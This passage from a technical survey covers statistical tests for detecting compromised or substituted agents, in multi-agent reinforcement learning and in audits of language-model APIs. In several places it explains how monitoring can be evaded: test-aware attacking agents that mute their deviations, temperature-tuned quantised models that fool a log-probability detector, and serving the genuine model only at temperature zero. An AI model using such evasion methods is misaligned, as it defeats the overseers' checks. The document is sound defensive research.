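| Predator-prey | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In StarCraft, agents have more than ten actions, and the predictor gives some of them very low probabilities. An attack that picks one of these is easy to detect. The predator-prey game has only five actions, and in the first few steps they are almost equally likely, so the score stays near 0 with or without an attack. Episodes last only 25 steps, which leaves little time for the score to move away from 0 afterwards.

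In the ten-agent StarCraft scenario, detection took fewer than ten steps on average with almost no false alarms. It took about 20 steps or fewer when the attack began at a random point in the first half of an episode of up to 150 steps. The figures in the table use the average over all steps so far, so normal behaviour before the attack dilutes the evidence. Kazari and colleagues found that a short window made detection slower at a false alarm rate of 1%, even though it should reduce this dilution. An average over a few steps varies more by chance, so it needs a lower threshold.

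An agent that knows about the test can make its deviations less visible. Kazari and colleagues found that such an agent could usually do little harm, but in the foraging game it could do as much as an unrestrained attack, and the test detected it in only about one episode in five.

### Continuous actions

A robot's motors take continuous commands, so a predictor cannot list every possible action and give each a probability. Dividing each command into three levels would make the list finite, but it would have 243 combinations for five commands and 19,683 for nine. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) instead predict a multivariate normal distribution. The network outputs a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which together take 20 numbers for five commands and 54 for nine.

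The score is again the logarithm of the density at the chosen action divided by the highest density. For a normal distribution this simplifies to

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

This is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the action lies from the prediction, relative to the predicted spread. If the prediction is correct, z has mean −d/2 and variance d/2, where d is the number of commands. Unlike the score for discrete actions, z has the same expected value in every situation, so the observer can check directly whether z departs from it.

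To do so, the observer runs two CUSUM procedures, one for unusually low scores and one for unusually high ones. These add up standardised deviations instead of multiplying wealth. For low scores, the running total is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (−d/2 − zₜ)/√(d/2) − κ).

Subtracting the slack κ at every step keeps small deviations from building up. An alarm sounds when either total passes its threshold.

The next table gives the AUC in four simulated games for three attacks: one trained to minimise the team's reward, one that acts at random, and one that shifts each action slightly. The percentages are the team's lost reward as a share of its loss under the reward-minimising attack.

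| Game | Commands | Reward-minimising | Random | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker (robots carry a package) | 4 | 0.996 | 0.995 (66%) | 0.674 (32%) |
| Tag (predators chase a prey) | 5 | 0.993 | 0.843 (91%) | 0.653 (31%) |
| World Comm (two competing groups) | 9 | 0.995 | 0.677 (66%) | 0.884 (27%) |
| Pistonball (pistons move a ball) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.997 (18%) | 0.581 (9%) |

The version with discrete levels did worse against the reward-minimising attack in every game, with AUCs from 0.758 to 0.972, but better against small shifts in Tag and World Comm.

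Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. World Comm is an exception, because random actions there reduced the team's reward by about a fifth, two-thirds of the damage done by the worst attack, but the AUC for detecting them was only 0.677.

Detection also depends on the shape of the predicted distribution. When the researchers treated the commands as independent, the AUC for random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. Normal agents coordinate their commands closely. A predictor that ignores this has to spread its probability widely, which makes random commands look less unusual.

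### When prediction error looks like deviation

With a learned predictor, the null hypothesis is that the teammate acts with the predicted probabilities. If the predictor is slightly wrong, this null is false even when the teammate follows its own policy perfectly. Tests that take π* as given, such as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's compliance test, then lose their guarantee against false alarms.

Suppose the predictor gives a rare action probability 0.10, and the observer bets that the real probability is 0.15. The observer multiplies its evidence by 1.5 when the teammate takes the rare action and by 0.944 otherwise. The table shows what typically happens for different real probabilities.

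| Real probability of the rare action | Average change in log evidence per step | Typical evidence after 1,000 steps | Typical evidence after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (predictor correct) | −0.0109 | 0.00002 | practically 0 |
| 0.12 | −0.0016 | 0.19 | 0.0003 |
| 0.13 | +0.0030 | 20 | 3 million |
| 0.15 | +0.0122 | 200,000 | more than 10²⁶ |

If the faithful teammate's real probability is 0.13, the error of three percentage points is enough to push the evidence past 100 after about 1,500 steps on average. The actions do not distinguish this teammate from one whose real policy has changed from 0.10 to 0.13.

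If the observer believes that the predicted probability of 0.10 could be too low by up to 0.02, it can use 0.12 instead when it calculates the bet. The 1% limit on false alarms then holds for every real probability up to 0.12, but detecting a change to 0.15 takes about 1,150 steps instead of about 380.

The slack in the 2025 detector has a similar effect. Suppose the predicted standard deviations in Multiwalker are all 5% too small. Without slack, a faithful robot's total tends to rise by about 0.15 per step, or 31 over a 200-step episode, about twice what chance alone would typically produce. A slack of 0.5 more than cancels this rise. In the experiments, raising the slack from 0 to 0.5 improved the AUC for detecting the reward-minimising attack in Multiwalker from 0.79 to 0.99, partly because slack also stops chance fluctuations from accumulating. Raising it to 1 left that AUC almost unchanged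 but cut the AUC for detecting random actions from 0.99 to 0.55.

Kazari and colleagues also checked their predictors on normal play. The average score in Multiwalker was −2.010, close to the theoretical value of −2, and the largest gap in any game was equivalent to about 0.03 standard deviations per step. This is reassuring for short episodes, but an average can hide errors that cancel, such as scores that are too low when the robots climb and too high on flat ground.

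It is safer to set the threshold using normal episodes that were not used in training. The observer could record the most extreme score in each of 499 such episodes and set the threshold at the fifth most extreme of these scores. As with the ranks in a Monte Carlo test, another normal episode then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, barring ties. This works even if the predictor is poor, because the recorded episodes contain the same prediction errors. It stops working when conditions change, for example if the robots move to rougher terrain.

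### Finding the agent at fault

A fault in one agent changes conditions for all the others. Its teammates may react in ways that were absent from the predictors' training data, and then look abnormal themselves. The results from 2023 and 2025 measure how often the compromised agent was detected, but not how often its teammates were wrongly flagged during an attack.

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, deal with this problem directly. They compare it to a row of dominoes in which the first to be pushed falls slowly while a later one falls dramatically. Their method has two stages:

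1. Shift each agent's observations slightly and measure how far its policy's response departs from a straight-line approximation. A large departure means that the agent is in a fragile state. The first agent to exceed its range from fault-free runs is the initial suspect.
2. Use the value functions learned in training to find which other agent's actions were most strongly amplifying the disturbance at the suspect just beforehand. Move the suspicion to that agent, and repeat until no stronger source remains.

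The method identified the true source of the failure in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the game and learning algorithm. It assumes that each failure starts with a single agent. It also needs access to the agents' networks, so a teammate that sees only actions could not use it.

Another approach compares agents with one another instead of with a hypothesised policy. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) does this in simulated grids of traffic lights, where each agent controls one junction. The method summarises how each agent moves between combinations of traffic conditions and signal phases, adds statistics on how the agents communicate, and ranks the agents by how unusual they look. With 100 agents, ten of them stuck on one phase, the AUC was 0.982, but results varied greatly between faults. Averaged over four kinds of fault and three proportions of faulty agents, the same version of the method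 had an AUC of 0.727 with 100 agents and 0.581 with 25.

A ranking alone does not determine which scores are high enough to flag. Murimi gives the detector the number of faulty agents, flags that many from the top of the ranking, and leaves the choice of threshold to future work. With ten of 100 agents stuck on one phase, between seven and eight of the ten flagged were faulty on average. An observer that always expected ten faults would also flag ten agents when all 100 were working properly. To avoid this, it would need to know how high the top scores usually are in a grid without faults, which again requires fault-free runs.

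*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) applies a related idea to teams of language-model agents, flagging any agent whose internal activations lie far from a prototype built from agents known to be normal. The prototype can be updated with agents that passed earlier checks, but a compromised agent that passes a check will then shift the prototype. The method limits this effect by updating the prototype slowly.

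### Replacing a rejected hypothesis

An observer that needs to predict another agent can respond to a rejection by adopting a new hypothesis. Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, studied what happens when all the players in a repeated game do this. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, gives a simple version of the rule for two players:

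1. Choose at random a hypothesis about the probabilities of the opponent's actions.
2. Play a nearly best response to that hypothesis.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
4. During a test, record how often the opponent plays each action over the next s rounds. If the frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a tolerance τ, go back to step 1. Otherwise keep the hypothesis and go back to step 2.

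When one player adopts a new hypothesis, it also changes its own play, which may make the other player's hypothesis false. Even so, if s is large enough and τ small enough, the players spend nearly all their time close to a Nash equilibrium, without needing prior knowledge of each other's strategies or payoffs. Hypotheses that do not fit tend to fail their tests, so the players keep searching. Once they happen to find hypotheses that fit each other's play, those hypotheses mostly pass their tests, and the players keep them for a long time.

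Young contrasts this with a theorem he and Foster proved in 2001. If players optimise perfectly but are sufficiently uncertain about each other's payoffs, then with positive probability at least one of them never learns to predict the others. The hypothesis testers avoid this result because their responses are only nearly optimal.

Random search can be very slow. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) limits the players to a grid of possible beliefs. With three actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible beliefs about one opponent, so two players choosing evenly at random would hit on a particular pair about once in 4,356 attempts. By Yang and Wu's formula, each attempt also needs a test of about 3,200 rounds to limit both kinds of error to 1% when the real probabilities lie 0.1 further from the belief than the tolerance allows.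 Yang and Wu chose a simple test and say that more powerful ones would also work.

In their version, a player may also drop a belief that has passed its test, and is more likely to do so when it expects a low payoff. If all players respond to low payoffs in the same way, this favours equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible.

Players that test repeatedly also have to deal with false alarms. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) presents an algorithm that tests two hypotheses about the other players: that they are playing an equilibrium computed in advance, and that their strategies are not changing. If it rejects both, it returns to its equilibrium strategy, forgets what it has learned and starts again. With tests of fixed length and strictness, false restarts would continue forever. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore lengthen the tests quickly enough that false rejections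 become rarer even as the tests become stricter. If the probability of a false rejection were 1/4 in the first test, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, and the tests were independent, a true hypothesis would have an even chance of never being rejected.

### Caution and removal

A new hypothesis helps the observer predict a teammate's actions, but it does not fix a teammate that has stopped doing its job. Kazari and colleagues suggest promptly removing the compromised agent or having the other agents adjust their policies.

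Removing a flagged agent can make a system perform worse. Murimi cut flagged traffic lights out of the communication network, so that the other agents ignored their messages. This did not reliably improve traffic, and in one case with noisy sensors it made traffic significantly worse. A faulty light still controls its junction when the others ignore it, and if the detector has flagged a working light by mistake, its neighbours lose useful information. An observer should therefore test both the detector and the planned response in simulation, including cases where the detector flags an agent wrongly.

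An observer can fall back on a cautious strategy, such as the maximin plan that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mention, without knowing who is at fault. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) extends this idea to a team in which an unknown, fixed group of members may replace their assigned actions just before carrying them out. Filtering messages cannot undo the damage, because the actions themselves cause it. The proposed learner never tries to identify the compromised members, so it cannot accuse the wrong one, but it also leaves them in the team.

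## Auditing language models against a reference

A language model is a policy in the sense used so far. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws the next token from these probabilities. The history is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far. An auditor can treat either each token or the whole answer as an action. The hypothesised policy π* is a reference model, such as one that a regulator has certified or a provider advertises, together with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

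Most users reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers, so they cannot see which model replies. To save money, a provider may quantise the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits. It may also fine-tune the model or add hidden instructions. Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks, although some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

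Unlike Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's observer, an auditor of a language model can start a new conversation with each request, so it can send the same prompt many times and collect many actions from the same history. With only the outputs, the auditor can compare them with the reference model's answers. If it also has the reference's weights (the numbers that define the model), it can calculate how probable each token was under π*. If it also knows the random seed (which fixes the software's random draws), it can work out which token the reference would have produced.

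### Comparing answers alone

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an API with answers from the reference to the same prompts. (The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR, in 2025.) The similarity k of two answers is the number of positions at which they match. The test statistic estimates

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

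where y and y′ are reference answers and z and z′ are API answers. D is zero if the two models are the same, and positive if answers from the same source tend to match more often than answers from different sources. To get a p-value, the auditor can calculate the statistic many times for pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

D can also be zero when the models differ. Suppose the reference answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, while the API chooses each word separately by a fair coin toss. Any two answers match in one position on average, whichever models they come from, so D = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The test cannot detect this difference because it compares how often each word appears at each position and ignores which words occur together. Counting only identical answers as similar would remove this weakness, but long answers are so rarely identical that a small sample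 might contain no matches.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At the 5% level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.)

In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Meta Llama models served by one of nine companies. Since running models at 16-bit precision is common, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. At the 1% significance level, 11 of the 31 failed, including all four from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The test does not identify the cause of these differences. Each audit cost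 less than a dollar.

The test uses a fixed sample size, so an auditor that repeated it every week at the 1% level would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The method also works when the reference's weights are secret. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, answers that one service attributed to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from those of the official models.

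### Betting on a behaviour score

An auditor may care about one kind of behaviour more than about exact wording. Richter and colleagues give every answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and test whether the distribution of scores has changed. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the reference and one from the current model, and multiplies its wealth by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

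Here b is the score of the reference's answer, b′ is the score of the current model's answer, and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network with values between −½ and ½. The auditor trains it on earlier answers to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, so φ learns which scores have become more common and which have become less common.

If the two models have the same score distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the factor averages 1 when ε = 0, as a fair bet requires. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two score distributions as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most the tolerance ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Because 1 + ε is never larger than e^ε, the factor still averages at most 1.

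Researchers tried the test on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers to remove its safety training and saved ten altered versions along the way. They compared every version with its original at the 5% significance level, in 48 runs of up to 2,000 prompts. Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more from the original.

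When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. When they did the same with the ten altered Llama versions, nine produced no false alarms and one produced false alarms in two of 24 runs (8%). This does not contradict the guarantee, because with a true rate of 5%, two or more false alarms in 24 runs would happen about a third of the time.

The tolerance reduces power more than their analysis implies. Even an ideal bet can fail to detect a distance above ε, contrary to their claim that it eventually detects any such distance. Suppose the score is 1 for a toxic answer and 0 for any other, and toxic answers rise from 10% to 15%. The distance is then just under 0.05. Without the tolerance, the best possible bet gains about 0.0057 in log wealth per prompt, and the auditor reaches a wealth of 20 after about 520 prompts. Dividing by e^ε subtracts ε from that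 gain. With ε = 0.0038, the auditor needs about 1,550 prompts. With ε = 0.01, its log wealth falls on average, so it will probably never detect the change, although the distance is almost five times the tolerance.

In their experiments, Richter and colleagues estimated distances from the growth of the bets, which largely avoids this mismatch. They got the value of 0.0038 by comparing Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected increased toxicity in all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. One of these, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

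### Log-probabilities from the provider

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the chosen token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of 710 endpoints checked on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. An auditor who sees these probabilities may need only a few answers to notice that a model's probability for a token has changed from 0.50 to 0.52, whereas one who sees only the chosen tokens needs thousands.

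The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, however, because computers round intermediate results and the order of the calculations depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send the prompt "x" several times in each of two periods and ask for one output token each time. They average each token's log-probability in each period, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens. They then shuffle the responses between the periods to estimate how large this statistic would be by chance.

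They compared the method with Model Equality Testing on 290 altered versions of five small models. The AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.915 for log-probabilities and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly testing for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146 at GPT-4.1's prices. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with either test.

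Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months, and found 37 suspected changes. They reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum, rather than using the p-value. The threshold is strict, but they could not measure the false alarm rate because they did not know when providers had changed something. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

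This monitoring compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones, so it cannot detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the first day unless the auditor also collects log-probabilities from a trusted copy of the correct model.

### Ranking answers under the reference model

If the provider returns only text but the auditor has the reference's weights, the auditor can calculate the reference's probabilities for that text. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, works as follows:

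1. Send a prompt to the API once, and to the reference 100 times.
2. Score all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, find its place in the reference's list of possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and take the logarithm of that place. The score is the average of these logarithms.
3. Calculate the fraction of reference answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
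4. Repeat for 100 prompts, and test whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An answer whose three tokens were the reference's first, first and eighth choices scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3 = 0.69. If the API runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, as in a Monte Carlo test. The final step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²,

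where n is the number of prompts and r₁ to rₙ are the fractions in increasing order. With three prompts, fractions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.03, while 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.60.

The auditor sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary questions from real users, so a provider has little chance of recognising the audit and sending the auditor's prompts to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that secretly use an altered model for only some requests. They varied this share from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. Each test used 100 API requests and a 5% significance level, so rejecting at random would give an average power of 0.05.

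| Alteration | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Both tests detect hidden instructions well, but they can barely detect 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. An 8-bit model's probabilities are so close to the original's that 100 short answers contain very little evidence of a difference.

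The two tests gave very different results on one real endpoint, Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service. Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. The test had correctly detected a difference in the outputs, but few customers would care about that difference.

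A provider can also tune an altered model to pass a test that uses only the reference's probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues studied a detector based on the average log-probability of the tokens. They adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until this average matched the reference's, which reduced detection to near chance. The tuned model is an impostor like those that defeat any single additive score. Zhu and colleagues have not tested whether a provider that knew about their rank test could tune a model to pass it.

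### Fixing the random seed

When the auditor knows the seed, the provider has almost no freedom left. Karvonen and colleagues use the Gumbel-max method, which many systems use to draw tokens. The model gives each token a logit, a number that is higher for more probable tokens. The software adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and chooses the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The same seed always produces the same noise.

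Suppose there are three tokens and the temperature is 1. The reference's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities, and the seed produces the noise shown here.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Gap to the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.40 | −2.70 | 2.80 |

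With this seed, the reference produces B. The score is 0 if the provider returns B and 0.41 if it returns A, even though A was the most likely token before the random draw. A test that used only probabilities would not flag A as unusual.

A single mismatch does not prove cheating, because rounding differences between computers can change the winner when two totals are almost equal, though the gap is then tiny. Quantisation changes the logits more, causing more mismatches and larger gaps. For example, if it raised A's logit by 0.3 and lowered B's by 0.2, A would win if its total had been less than 0.5 behind B's. Over 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, so most individual tokens provide little evidence. The auditor therefore caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

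Karvonen and colleagues used three models, with honest runs on two kinds of graphics processor. The table gives the AUC restricted to false alarm rates below 1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Chance is again 0.5. In the "8-bit cache" column, the model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens at lower precision.

| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
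|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.998 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper emphasises the AUC of 0.9993 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, calculated without the restriction on false alarms. The restricted value of 0.977 is more relevant to an auditor that must avoid false accusations.

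On mixed hardware, the method did not detect the change in temperature. A slightly higher temperature slightly increases the noise, which rarely changes which token wins. In the three-token example, multiplying the noise by 1.1 still leaves B ahead. Honest runs on the other type of processor had an average gap of about 0.02, larger than the gap from the wrong temperature, so the threshold had to be too high to detect the change. When the auditor and provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The average log-probability is easy to manipulate in other ways, but it did detect this change on mixed hardware, so an auditor should calculate both.

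This is a calibrated test on a fixed batch of tokens, not a sequential one. It also needs the provider to accept a seed and disclose how its software generates the noise. At temperature zero there is no noise and the model always picks the most likely token, so an auditor with the weights can check any provider without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could still run the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

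A provider willing to do more could send compressed records of the model's internal calculations. With these, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999. But the records show only that the right model processed the text, since the provider could have produced the text some other way and then run it through the model.

### What each null hypothesis covers

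All of these methods compare a model with a reference, but they test different claims.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Example of a change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers to the chosen prompts have the same distribution | New behaviour on other prompts |
| Richter and colleagues | Behaviour scores have the same distribution, within a tolerance | False answers that are no more toxic |
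| Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities of the first token after one short prompt have not changed | A setting that only makes answers shorter |
| Zhu and colleagues | API answers rank evenly among reference answers | Different words with similar log-ranks |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Each token is the one the reference would produce with this seed, apart from rounding | Special treatment of prompts outside the audit |

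A model with the same distribution of behaviour scores as the reference may still follow a very different policy. The test can also miss changes in behaviour on particular topics, because Richter and colleagues pool the scores from all prompts. Suppose half the prompts are about religion and half about sport, and the reference gives toxic answers to 10% of each. If the new model gives toxic answers to 20% of the religion prompts and none of the sport prompts, the overall distribution is the same and the null hypothesis is still true. An auditor who cares about such shifts should run a separate test for each topic, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

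The seed-based null hypothesis is stricter than π = π*. A provider that ran the right model with the wrong seed would be following the hypothesised policy exactly, but the test would flag it within about 100 tokens. This strictness makes cheating difficult, but the auditor must rule out a seed error before accusing the provider of cheating.

The right null hypothesis depends on what the provider promised. A regulator that certified a chatbot as safe may want to allow harmless updates, so it should test behaviour scores. If a provider promised a customer a particular model at full precision, it promised a policy, and the customer should use the ranks or the seed if possible. In either case, a pass covers only the kinds of prompts in the audit. *Real Money, Fake Models* gives the same warning about Model Equality Testing and does not accept it as proof that a provider is serving the right model.

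### Testing whether an agent succeeds

Similar statistics can answer a different question about language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and may use tools such as web search. Sadhuka and colleagues test whether the current run will end in a correct answer. A separate model, called a verifier, scores each step. A classifier trained on past runs then uses the scores so far to estimate the probability g that the run will succeed. If a share s of all runs succeed, the evidence against success is

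[(1 − g)/g] × [s/(1 − s)].

Suppose 80% of runs succeed. If g has fallen to 0.5 after three steps, the evidence is 1 × 4 = 4. If g then falls to 0.2, the evidence rises to 4 × 4 = 16. An operator can stop a run when the evidence passes a threshold. On one dataset, stopping runs this way kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

An agent that follows π* exactly will sometimes fail, and a different agent may succeed just as often, so an alarm here does not suggest that someone has replaced the agent.

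*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests whether an agent's success rate has dropped by more than a chosen margin after an update. The result is a pass, a fail or, if there have been too few runs to decide, "inconclusive". Bhardwaj estimates that a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 to detect a drop of 10 percentage points with 90% power at the 5% level. In experiments with five models and three kinds of task, Wald's sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78%.

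An agent's behaviour can change a lot with little change in its success rate. Bhardwaj also summarises each run as a short list of numbers describing, among other things, which tools the agent used, and compares the averages before and after an update. This method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time in a case where comparing success rates never did. It is closer to testing the agent's policy, but it still compares summaries of whole runs.

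### Testing a tool-using agent action by action

None of these methods tests a tool-using agent's choices one action at a time against a reference policy. The token-based methods could in principle check every word of an agent's output, but an auditor may care only about what the agent does. Many token strings can express the same tool call, so calculating the reference's probability for a call means summing over all of them, which is impractical.

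An auditor that can run the reference could avoid this problem by combining ranks with betting. Before each action, it would give the reference the agent's real history, including the results of earlier tool calls, and draw nine next actions. It would rank the agent's action together with these nine by a score fixed in advance, such as the number of files an action would change, and break ties at random. If the agent follows the reference policy, its action has probability 1/10 of taking each rank in every round, whatever happened before.

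The auditor could therefore bet that the agent's action will have the highest score of the ten, multiplying its wealth by 3 if it does and by 7/9 if it doesn't. For a faithful agent, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the wealth is an e-process. If a deviating agent's action ranked highest in 40% of rounds, the auditor's wealth would typically reach 100 after about 16 actions. The auditor would not need to know any probabilities, but it would have to run the reference nine times for every action it checked.
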